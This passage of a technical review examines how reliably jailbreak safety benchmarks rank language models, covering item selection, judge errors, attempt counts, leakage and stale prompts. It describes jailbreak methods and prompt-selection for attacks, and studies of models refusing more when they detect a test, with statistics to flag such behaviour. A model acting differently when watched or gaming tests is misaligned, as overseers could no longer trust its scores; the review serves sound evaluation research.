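where $s_j^2$ is the variance of outcomes on item $j$ across models and $s^2$ is the variance of the models' total scores. Sijtsma points out that alpha is at most equal to the true reliability if errors on different items are unrelated, although an estimate from a small sample can exceed it. Several versions of one seed break the condition and can make alpha too high.

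This check needs many held-out models. With 20 models, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.80 runs from 0.55 to 0.92, so noise could explain the whole shortfall. With 50 models, it runs from 0.67 to 0.88.

### Does refusal depend on one ability or several?

A short test is most likely to keep its meaning if all its items reflect one underlying ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for such abilities with factor analysis, which tries to explain the correlations between many scores with a few underlying factors. They applied it to 134 models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

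They named the first factor refusal strictness. It had HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a benchmark of stylistically altered requests at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, at the other. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer formed the second factor, truthfulness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions, formed the third, contextual harm.

The evidence for more than one factor is clearer than the evidence for three. One standard measure of fit, which should usually be at least 0.95, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, but a version of another test supported only two. The Bayesian criterion also favoured two factors when the team fitted a model directly to the individual items.

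The third factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks score responses. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two in the collection that judge responses by matching strings of text, so a model whose refusals use unusual wording could lose points on both. Scoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would show how much of the factor remains.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found something closer to a single ability. They tested 61 configurations of commercial models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, with ten responses to each prompt. The first factor accounted for 7.37 times as much variance as the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required before fitting a single-ability model. On XSafety, another multilingual set, the ratio was 3.31, just above that threshold.

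These findings are compatible with those of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. MultiJail contains no tests of truthfulness or unnecessary refusal, and one judge scored all the responses. The 61 configurations also came from only 16 base models, many run at several randomness settings, which could make responses look more alike. The lower ratio on XSafety may come from noise, since the team collected only one response per prompt for it. When the team simulated tests of a single ability, the first factor explained 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten.

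### Averages that mix opposite tendencies

Combining several benchmarks into one score creates a problem that no choice of prompts can solve. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, but both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

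The team averaged each model's scores on the three benchmarks and tried to reproduce the resulting ranking using 25 adaptively chosen items. The rank correlation was 0.79. It rose to 0.96 when they reversed the sign of OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests counted in the same direction as refusing harmful ones.

This happens because opposite tendencies cancel. If each ability has a variance of 1, the sum of the three has a variance of about 1.9 with the original signs and 7.7 after the reversal. The true differences between models become much larger, while the noise from using only 25 items stays about the same. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard also raised the rank correlation for the average of all eight benchmarks from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 random items. No item-selection method tested improved on the original random result by that much.

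The reversed average is a good measure of how strict a model is, but its higher correlation does not make it a better safety score. Suppose one model refuses every request and another refuses only the harmful ones. On a simple average of the three original scores, the first model gets 67% and the second gets 100%. The reversal swaps the two scores. A buyer who wants a safe and useful model should therefore look at harmful and harmless requests separately.

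### Benchmarks that measure more than one thing

The same problem can arise within one benchmark. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, is an item response analysis that allows each question to depend on several abilities. It covered 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six on reasoning and ten on safety. The analysis identified two main abilities without using labels for what each benchmark measured.

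The table shows how strongly some benchmark scores correlated with each ability. It reverses the sign of the original safety scale, so a positive correlation means that higher scores go with safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | jailbreaks and harmless requests | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
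| StrongREJECT | harmful requests | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | harmful and harmless requests | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. The harmful prompts mostly reflected safety, while the harmless ones were more closely related to general reasoning. A tester who keeps the items that best measure safety may therefore drop the harmless ones, which can change how the models rank. For example, a model that refuses everything responds correctly to 89% of the full set, while one that refuses 95% of the harmful prompts and answers all the harmless ones scores 96%. On the harmful prompts alone, the first model scores 100% and the second scores 95%.

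Ai2 found that 10% of the questions, chosen for how well they separated models and to cover a range of difficulty, generally gave nearly the same picture of the models' safety and reasoning as the full set. But it chose those questions from the same benchmarks it had used to estimate the models' abilities, so it was comparing the short test with a full test that contained it. The plain average score did slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their expected performance on held-out items.

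The abilities that emerge depend on which benchmarks are analyzed. Ai2 included six reasoning tests and found a reasoning factor, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included none and so could not have found one in the same way. Ai2 analyzed only models released by March 2025, so newer models might show a different pattern.

### Prompts that work differently in different languages

A prompt can also be a fair test in one setting and a poor one in another. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, which means that test-takers with the same ability have different chances of passing an item because they belong to different groups. Zhang, Patel and colleagues treated languages as the groups and added three terms to the two-parameter model. For model $m$, prompt $j$ and language $L$, the probability of a safe response is

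$$P_{mjL} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j[(\theta_m+\delta_{mL})-(b_j+\gamma_L+\tau_{jL})]}}.$$

Here $\delta_{mL}$ is the change in the model's ability in that language, $\gamma_L$ is the general difficulty of the language, and $\tau_{jL}$ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. A large $\tau_{jL}$ means that translation changes the prompt's difficulty by more than the model and language effects explain.

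Large values of $\tau$ were more common for requests about theft and weapons than for abstract subjects such as discrimination. Some came from translation errors, such as one that turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, and a few prompts gave odd results despite perfect translations, perhaps because they mentioned things foreign to the target culture.

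Models also differed in which language they were least safe in. Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest ASR in English, although models are usually expected to be least safe in languages with little training data. The Grok models complied with 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. An English-only subset would therefore make Grok look worse relative to GPT than the full ten-language set does.

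A tester could fit the same statistical model with attack types in place of languages, since attacks also seem to affect language models differently. But this requires a lot of data. The MultiJail analysis used 1.9 million responses.

The study also found that some of its prompts may be harmless. Native speakers noticed one that seemed so, which asked how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card. The team then had GPT-5.2 rate all 315 prompts, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. Someone has to read the prompts, because item statistics may not remove the harmless ones. If strict models refuse these and the judge marks helpful answers as unsafe, they could appear to separate models very well.

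### How rare but severe harms drop out

Choosing the most informative prompts tends to remove those that nearly every model refuses, because they reveal little about a typical model. Developers may put the most effort into training models to refuse the most dangerous requests, so these can be removed first.

Before selecting items, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 because they had no usable answers or because all the models behaved alike on them. A later model might fail some of the removed items.

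Suppose a benchmark has 400 prompts, including 20 about weapons of mass destruction that nearly all calibration models refuse. A tester keeps the 40 most informative prompts, which include none of those 20. Model X complies with ten of the weapons prompts and nothing else, so its ASR is 2.5% on the full set but 0% on the subset, which makes it look perfectly safe. Model Y complies with 12 less serious requests and has an ASR of 3% on the full set. A random subset of 40 prompts would have about a 66% chance of including at least one that X fails.

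Even the full set ranks X above Y, because an ASR counts every unsafe response equally. A tester who cares about severe harms should test them with a separate block of prompts and report that result on its own, even if the block barely helps with the ranking. If no response is unsafe, the block needs at least 59 randomly chosen prompts to rule out an ASR above 5% for that type of harm at 95% confidence.

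Ai2 warns that someone could also use item statistics to weaken a test on purpose, by finding and removing the most informative safety questions so that an unsafe model could pass. Publishing the selection rule and the rejected prompts would make this easier to detect.

### Validating a proposed subset

Smith and colleagues recommended nine procedures for checking a short form, which *Development of the Spence Children’s Anxiety Scale* lists. They include preserving the range of content, testing the short form on an independent sample, checking whether it has the same factors, and weighing the time saved against the loss of validity. For a jailbreak benchmark with 264 seeds and eleven attacks, a tester could adapt them as follows:

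1. Decide whether the subset has to rank models, estimate ASRs or show that an ASR is below a limit. List the types of harm, attacks and languages that it has to cover.
2. Read the prompts and remove any that are harmless or badly translated. Put the most severe harms in a separate block.
3. Check how scores on different parts of the benchmark correlate. Report parts separately if they measure different things or if a high score on one goes with a low score on another.
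4. Randomly divide the seeds into two halves of 132. Choose the subset from the first half, using only calibration models, and keep related models together so that no family appears in both the calibration and held-out groups.
5. Fix the subset, then collect new responses from the held-out models to the subset and to the second half of the seeds. Have a different judge score the second half, and have people check a sample from both.
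6. Calculate the correlation between the two scores and correct it for unreliability. Do the same for 100 random subsets of the same size from the first half.
7. Repeat the comparison among models with similar ASRs, and count how often close pairs change order.
8. Compare the types of harm and attack in the subset with the list from the first step.

With 50 held-out models and a 100-prompt subset, the fifth step requires 5,000 responses for the subset and 72,600 for the second half of the benchmark. Collecting that many responses makes sense for a test that many people will use for a long time. If the chosen subset does no better than the random ones in the sixth step, the tester should use a random subset, which needs no calibration models and isn't biased toward dropping the prompts that most models refuse.

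## How much do the judge and the number of attempts change the ranking?

Adding prompts, or choosing them better, reduces only the error that comes from the sample of prompts. Judging errors remain, so a longer test only narrows the margin of error around a wrong result. The number of attempts matters too, because a model given fifty chances to comply with a request will fail more often than one given a single chance.

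### What a faulty judge does to an ASR

Two rates describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it marks as unsafe, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as unsafe. A model with a true ASR of $a$ gives an unsafe response with probability $a$, and the judge catches it with probability TPR. The model gives a safe response with probability $1-a$, and the judge flags it anyway with probability FPR. The expected measured ASR is therefore

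$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-a) = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,a.$$

If every model has the same TPR and FPR, and TPR is higher than FPR, the expected order of the models is still correct, but the gaps between their measured ASRs shrink. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, true ASRs of 10% and 15% become 18% and 22%. Detecting the difference would then take about 1,230 prompts instead of 350, by the earlier formula for two models on shared prompts and assuming that the judge's errors on the two models are unrelated.

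Unequal rates are worse, since they can create a gap where there is none. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. A tester might attribute the 14-point gap to chance with 30 prompts, but it would look conclusive with 3,000.

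Small false-positive rates matter most for very safe models. Suppose a model has a true ASR of 1% and the judge has an FPR of 2%. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are unsafe and 9,900 are safe. A judge that catches all 100 unsafe responses also flags 198 safe ones, so two thirds of the flagged responses are false positives and the measured ASR is about 3%. A second model with a true ASR of 2% would measure about 2.5% if the judge's FPR on its responses were only 0.5%. The less safe model would then rank as safer, although the judge is at least 98% accurate on both.

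### Do judges reverse the order of models?

The choice of judge sometimes changes the ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored the same attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an attack success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. In the same study, both judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, which rarely happened with other models.

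Nguyen and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with eight attack families on three small open-weight models and 50 AdvBench requests. They used three judging procedures: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model following StrongREJECT's scoring rubric. Attacks that translated the requests into low-resource languages ranked first of the eight by the phrase search, with a 96.0% success rate, and last by the rubric, with 2.7%. The team read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which gave no help but contained no refusal phrases.

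That result ranks attacks. Averaging the same data over the eight attacks gives a ranking of the models:

| Model | Keyword search | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |

The ASRs vary widely between judges, but the order of the models is the same in every column. This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the judge, though these three models differ so much that they are easy to rank. The order was less stable on individual attacks. On one that repeatedly rephrases the request, Llama 2 ranked as the least safe of the three under the classifier, at 60%, and the safest under the rubric, at 8%. Such reversals are more likely to affect a short test with only one or two kinds of attack than one that averages over many.

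### How accurate are current judges?

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The first set has 400 responses from four models. The second has 330 from GPT-4o mini and is harder to judge because it contains no explicit refusals. Mu used the same general-purpose language model for every judge that needed one.

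JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT's rubric came second, at 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on the harder set, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were unsafe according to the human labels.

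Even the best of these error rates would be too high for ranking very safe models if it applied to all their responses. At an FPR of 5.8%, a model with a true ASR of 1% would have a measured ASR of nearly 7%. The rate should be lower for a model that refuses plainly, because plain refusals are easy to recognise. A model that refuses by redirecting the conversation may get more false positives than an equally safe model that just declines.

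Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a success. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built the 330-response set in *JailMeter*, counted only complete, clear answers to the original question. Mu counted partly successful responses in the other set as successes. Huang and colleagues also list jailbreak studies with different definitions, which count any non-refusal, any harmful content or any breach of a company's policy. A model that starts to help but leaves out the harmful details looks unsafe if any non-refusal counts as a success, and may look safe under the other definitions. The three people who labelled the 400-response set also disagreed on some responses, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

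*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found judges to be much less reliable. It used 100 HarmBench requests, four open-weight models and five attack methods, including plain requests. People labelled 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT's trained judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's.

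HarmBench's judge was 88.3% accurate on Mu's first set, so the two studies seem to contradict each other. The main reason for the discrepancy is probably that people labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept the safe responses that a judge is most likely to misclassify, so the near-chance accuracy doesn't apply to a whole benchmark. The 13-point difference between the two models is more worrying for a ranking, because it suggests that the judge makes more errors on some models than on others.

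Using several judges doesn't solve the problem. For some requests, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The study also tried keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, which raised their average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the study used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. A short test built this way would also lean toward harms that are easy to recognise.

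### Correcting the measured ASR

If the tester knows the judge's two error rates, the formula for the measured ASR can be solved for the true one. Writing $\hat p$ for the measured ASR, the result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

$$\hat a = \frac{\hat p - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

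The tester estimates both rates from a sample of human-labelled responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a method for choosing the mix of labelled responses to shorten the confidence interval. The correction works poorly when the judge is weak, because dividing by a small difference magnifies every error in the estimates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using the TPR and FPR from one labeled sample to correct every model's ASR requires the judge to err equally on all of them. This correction cannot improve a ranking, because putting every measured ASR through the same formula cannot change their order. It can also exaggerate a false gap. In the example with two systems whose true ASR is 50%, the average rates are a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%. Correcting with these averages turns the measured 46% and 60% into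 38% and 62%, which widens the gap from 14 points to 23 when it should be zero. Correcting with separate rates for each system gives 50% for both.

### One attempt or fifty

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that ASRs can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). Judge errors violate measurement validity, and so do test prompts that aren't really harmful. In one published set of 160 prompts, the team examined the ten about political activities and found only one where complying would clearly break the policy in question.

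Differences in the number of attempts violate the first condition. Many jailbreak studies count a request as a success if any of several responses is unsafe. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of drawing an unsafe response, the chance of at least one in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of 1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 39% for 50 and 98% for 392. One study reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack, which had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, and 31% for a rival attack, which had only one.

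Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of extra attempts by sending 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 chat models and collecting 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the ASR for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (settings that make responses more random), but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with randomness. On another set of 160 prompts, resampling the plain requests 50 times at a high temperature gave the 7-billion-parameter model an ASR of 83% without a jailbreak. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

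Giving every model the same number of attempts makes the comparison fair, but the ranking can still depend on the number chosen. Suppose model A always complies with 20% of the prompts and never with the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of complying on each attempt at any prompt. With one attempt, A's ASR is 20% and B's is 10%. A's stays at 20% with more attempts, while B's rises to 27% with three and above 99% with fifty. A single-attempt test suits a tester who cares about ordinary use, and a test with many attempts suits one who is worried about persistent attackers.

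Nguyen and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind between two attacks on Vicuna. When a rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses per request and a fictional-scenario attack could use one, the rewriting attack had the higher ASR, 64% to 32%. When both could use up to five, the fictional-scenario attack had the higher ASR, 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The ranking of two models could also reverse if a tester took their ASRs from studies with different limits.

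More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a model never complies but the judge flags 1% of its safe responses, 50 attempts per request would produce a false ASR of about 39%. A second model that never complies would get about 5% if the judge flagged 0.1% of its responses. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times without any jailbreak. The ASR rose from 0% under all three judges with a single attempt to 100% by the keyword search, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. An informal reading of the responses gave about 42%. So the extra attempts exposed real failures, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the judge.

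*A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem with an attack that samples up to 10,000 responses per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request rather than stopping at the first.

### Running the same test twice

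A second run can give different results even with one attempt per prompt and the same judge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated Do-Not-Answer with a trained classifier as the judge and a temperature of zero, which should make responses nearly repeatable, and 2.8% of outcomes changed. On TruthfulQA, where the score depends on whether a measure of text similarity crosses a threshold, the typical model's outcome changed on 25% of items. A small change in wording can flip a score near the threshold, though the judges may not account for the whole difference because the two benchmarks also have different questions.

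This limits how well even the full benchmark can rank models. If two runs disagree on a share $d$ of the prompts, the random part of one outcome's variance averages $d/2$. If two neighbouring models on SORRY-Bench have true ASRs 1.15 points apart, and $d$ is assumed to be 2.8% there too, this randomness alone gives the difference between their measured ASRs on all 440 prompts a standard error of 0.8 points. The wrong model then comes out ahead about 7% of the time. Testing whether a subset reproduces the order from a single full run is therefore partly a test of whether it reproduces noise.

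Models behind an online service can also change without notice. One service's responses disagreed with those from two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, whereas ordinary variation would have produced about 2%. Ranking a new model against an older model's stored results is therefore risky.

### Splitting a fixed budget

A tester can spend money on more prompts, on repeated responses to the same prompts, or on people to check the judge. Repeated responses are usually the worst buy if the aim is a single-attempt ASR. Let $W = d/2$ be the random part of the variance and $B = a(1-a) - W$ the part that comes from differences between prompts. With $k$ prompts and $n$ responses to each,

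$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) = \frac{1}{k}\left(B + \frac{W}{n}\right).$$

For a fixed total of $kn$ responses, the standard error is smallest when each prompt is sent once ($n = 1$). With a true ASR of 10% and $d$ at 2.8%, the standard error is 1.7 points for 300 prompts sent once and 2.8 points for 100 prompts sent three times. Repeats make sense when the tester has run out of prompts or wants to measure how a model holds up under repeated attempts.

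For human checks, an efficient design is to let the judge score everything and have people read a random sample of the responses it flagged and another of those it passed. If the judge flags a share $\hat p$ of all responses, and people find that shares $c_1$ of the flagged sample and $c_0$ of the passed sample are unsafe, the corrected ASR is

$$\hat a = \hat p\,c_1 + (1-\hat p)\,c_0.$$

One of the estimators in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* is equivalent to this for yes-or-no verdicts. The second term is needed because checking only the flagged responses would miss every failure the judge overlooked.

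The next table compares ways of spending $200 on one model with a true ASR of 10%. It assumes that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and that human labels are correct. It also assumes that each response and automated verdict costs one cent and that each human label costs $1.84, the figure from Souly and colleagues.

| How the tester spends $200 | Prompts | Human labels | Standard error | Bias |
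|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read one response per prompt | 108 | 108 | 2.9 points | none |
| People read three responses per prompt | 36 | 108 | 4.7 points | none |
| Judge, with checks on 40 flagged and 67 passed responses | 300 | 107 | 2.0 points | none |
| Judge, with checks on 42 flagged and 61 passed responses | 1,000 | 103 | 1.7 points | none |
| Judge alone | 20,000 | 0 | 0.2 points | +3.5 points |

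Going from 108 prompts to 300 helps a good deal, but going to 1,000 adds much less, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels. More prompts would be worth buying if the judge were accurate, but with a worse judge the money would be better spent on labels. The standard errors for the mixed designs are only approximate. Just over 1% of the responses that the judge passed are unsafe, so a sample of 61 will often contain none, in which case the tester needs an interval that allows for undetected failures.

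To rank two close models, it is most useful to read their responses to prompts where the judge gave them different verdicts, since these determine which model comes out ahead. The tester should read both models' responses without knowing which model wrote which. The tester also needs to read a smaller random sample from the remaining prompts, because the judge may have given both models the same verdict and been wrong about one of them.

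## Does a subset keep working for newer models and newer attacks?

A subset that ranks today's models well may not rank newer ones well. Newer models may refuse nearly every prompt in it, attackers may switch to methods it doesn't contain, and developers may train on the prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters describe only the group of models used to estimate them, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they have not shown that their short tests will stay informative for future models. Neither team calibrated on older models and tested on newer ones. On general benchmarks, most selection methods did worse than random selection when the new models were much stronger.

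### When models refuse almost everything

Sixty-seven models responded safely to more than 95% of Anthropic's 1,000 red-team prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory can still distinguish these models because their abilities are widely spread. Only 19 models exceeded 95% on HarmBench, and none did on AIR-Bench, SafetyBench or WMDP-Bio.

The number of unsafe responses affects how much of that spread can be distinguished from noise. A model with 43 unsafe responses clearly differs from a model with one, because the 95% Wilson intervals for their ASRs (3.2% to 5.7% and 0.02% to 0.6%) don't overlap.

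The models in between are much harder to separate. If the counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the square root of a count has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so two counts differ significantly when their square roots are about 1.4 apart. Starting from one unsafe response, the next distinguishable counts are roughly 6, 14, 27 and 43. That gives about five distinguishable levels for 67 models. There would be six or seven if sharing prompts gives a correlation of 0.5 between models. These estimates are optimistic at the safe end, because an exact test needs about eight unsafe responses, rather than six, to distinguish a model from one with a single unsafe response.

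Ability estimates cannot add evidence that the responses lack. When a model passes nearly every prompt, $P_j(1-P_j)$ is almost equal to $1-P_j$. If all prompts have discrimination $a$, the total information is therefore about

$$I(\theta) \approx a^2 \times (\text{expected number of unsafe responses}).$$

With a discrimination of 1 and the usual prior, the standard error of a model's estimated ability rises from 0.15 at 43 expected unsafe responses to 0.71 at one. Two models with one unsafe response each can also get different estimates if they failed on different prompts, because failing on a more discriminating prompt lowers the estimate more. The order of the safest models can therefore depend on the estimated discrimination of a single prompt. Models with no unsafe responses all get the same estimate.

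Shortening the test makes the ceiling effect worse. The model with 43 unsafe responses has about a 10% chance of refusing all of 51 randomly drawn prompts, and the model with one unsafe response has a 95% chance.

### Attacks that stop working

Jailbreak prompts become less effective as developers respond to them. Huang and colleagues ran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that attack success rates were generally lower for newer models, most clearly within the same model family. Over time, every model comes to refuse more of the prompts in a subset built this way.

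Some prompts may instead work better on newer models. Huang and colleagues also found that small models sometimes had lower ASRs than large ones because they couldn't follow complicated jailbreak instructions. A more capable successor might follow them and comply. Prompt difficulties therefore don't all shift by the same amount between generations, and a subset can lose its ability to rank models even when its average ASR looks reasonable.

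Fixed tests also miss attacks that appear later. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a study of a filter that screens live traffic to a chatbot, points out that a filter can do well on standard test suites and still fail on threats that emerged after those suites were released. It includes new test sets for three jailbreak techniques and three types of harm that came up during the filter's updates.

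A superficial defence can score well on an old subset. Maple and colleagues note that developers may train a system to reject anything that looks like a known jailbreak, including harmless requests. The system's ASR on old attacks then falls, although it may be no better at resisting new ones. A tester can check for this by putting harmless requests in the same jailbreak formats and counting the refusals.

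### Building new prompt sets from new attacks

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues designed Jailbreak Distillation, a method for choosing 500 jailbreak prompts, partly to make an outdated set easier to replace. They ran the attacks on four "development models" of 7 to 9 billion parameters, scored each resulting prompt from 0 to 4 by how many of these models it jailbroke, and used the scores to select the 500.

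The team runs the resource-intensive attacks only while building the set. To update it, the team adds a newer model or attack and repeats the process. All later models still get identical prompts, whereas running a fresh attack against each model would give them different ones.

One selection rule takes the 500 highest-scoring prompts and breaks ties at random. Another goes through the seeds in turn and picks the prompt for each that defeats the most development models not yet defeated on that seed. A third combines the two by taking the best prompt for each of the 200 seeds and filling the other 300 places with the highest-scoring remaining prompts.

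The next table compares these rules on ten models that were not used to build the set. The last column shows the share of the 200 seeds on which at least one prompt succeeded, averaged over the ten models.

| Choice of prompts | Seeds included | Seeds with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 100% | 18.4% |
| Random choice | 95% | 66.7% |
| Best for each seed | 100% | 85.4% |
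| Mixture | 100% | 81.0% |
| Most successful overall | 77.5% | 66.9% |

Choosing the most successful prompts gave the highest average ASR but exposed failures on no more seeds than random choice did. It left out more than a fifth of the seeds and concentrated on the easiest ones to break.

This rule separated fewer pairs of models than random choice did because several models had ASRs close to the 100% maximum. On the most successful prompts, the models ranked fifth to eighth for safety had ASRs between 90.2% and 97.4%, each with a 95% margin of around two points. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues recognise this trade-off and suggest choosing the selection rule according to the purpose of the test. For a ranking, the best prompt for each seed is a reasonable compromise, since it separated almost as many pairs as random choice and covered every seed.

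In a wider check, the most successful prompts had an ASR above 60% on all 13 models tested, including OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Ten of the 13 had higher ASRs than the development models' average. However, a version of Llama 3 with an added internal defence, which is among the ten models in the table but not among the 13, had an ASR of only 7.0%.

The team found little sign that the set favours or penalises relatives of the development models. When they rebuilt it without the Llama or Gemma development models, the ASRs of related test models changed by at most 1.6 points. Leaving out one family at a time still reversed the order of two or three of the 45 pairs of models. Updating the set can therefore change a ranking slightly even if no model has changed, so testers should run some of the same models on both versions before interpreting a new order. The newest models tested date from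 early 2025, so it is unclear how well the prompts would work on models released since.

### Prompts that models have seen, and tests they recognise

Once a prompt set is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a study of benchmark reliability, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. They add that developers can optimise against a public judge.

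Leakage distorts scores more on a short test than on a long one. Suppose a model complies with 20% of a 400-prompt benchmark, and its developer trains it to refuse the 40 prompts in a published random subset. If nothing else changes, its ASR falls to 0% on the subset but only to 18% on the full set.

MLCommons withholds its jailbreak prompts and the identity of the attacks, but lets authorised auditors examine them. AILuminate has public practice prompts and private official ones, and comparing a model's results on the two can reveal leakage. If both halves are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. At an ASR of 5%, a difference of about 0.6 percentage points would be significant with 12,000 prompts in each half. With 300 in each, the difference would have to be about 3.5 points, so a short test can detect only severe leakage. Private prompts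 can also leak, because testing a model through a company's online service sends the prompts to that company.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared four models in English and five Indian languages, with and without a cue that they were taking a safety test. On average, the cue raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13.8 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. Refusals also rose with a cue that did not contain the words "test" or "evaluation".

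If every model's refusals rose equally, the ranking would stay the same. But a model that recognises a benchmark could gain an advantage over one that doesn't, and 13.8 points is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models. The experiment used a deliberate cue, so it doesn't show how often ordinary benchmark prompts have the same effect.

### Checking for unusual response patterns

A model that behaves more cautiously on only part of a test may leave a strange pattern of responses, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for this with a person-fit statistic, a tool that exam boards use to spot cheating. With $P_j$ as the fitted chance of a safe response to prompt $j$, and $x_j$ equal to 1 for a safe response, the log-likelihood of a model's responses is

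$$\ell = \sum_j \bigl[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\bigr].$$

The statistic is the observed value minus the value expected at the model's estimated ability, divided by the standard deviation. A very low result means the pattern is unlikely for an ordinary model with that ability.

The team told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

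| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by response pattern |
|---|---|
| On its weakest type of harm | 90% |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every prompt | 35% |

General caution is hard to detect because it looks like higher ability. Comparing the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate caught 84% of runs with this kind of caution, and the two checks together caught 94 to 97% of runs of each kind. The comparison works only if the earlier estimate reflects normal behaviour, so it would miss a model that had always been more cautious in tests.

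The team tested these checks only on models instructed to change their behaviour. It has not shown that the checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

Short tests built for efficiency may also weaken the pattern check. An adaptive test is designed to select prompts that the model has a 50% chance of passing. If every $P_j$ were 0.5, all patterns would be equally likely and none could look suspicious. The check needs some easy and some hard prompts to work.

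### Putting old and new prompts on one scale

Replacing stale prompts makes scores harder to compare across years. If last year's models had an average ASR of 20% on the old set and this year's have 15% on a new one, the models may be safer or the prompts may be easier to refuse. Exam boards deal with this by linking, which usually means keeping some items in both versions.

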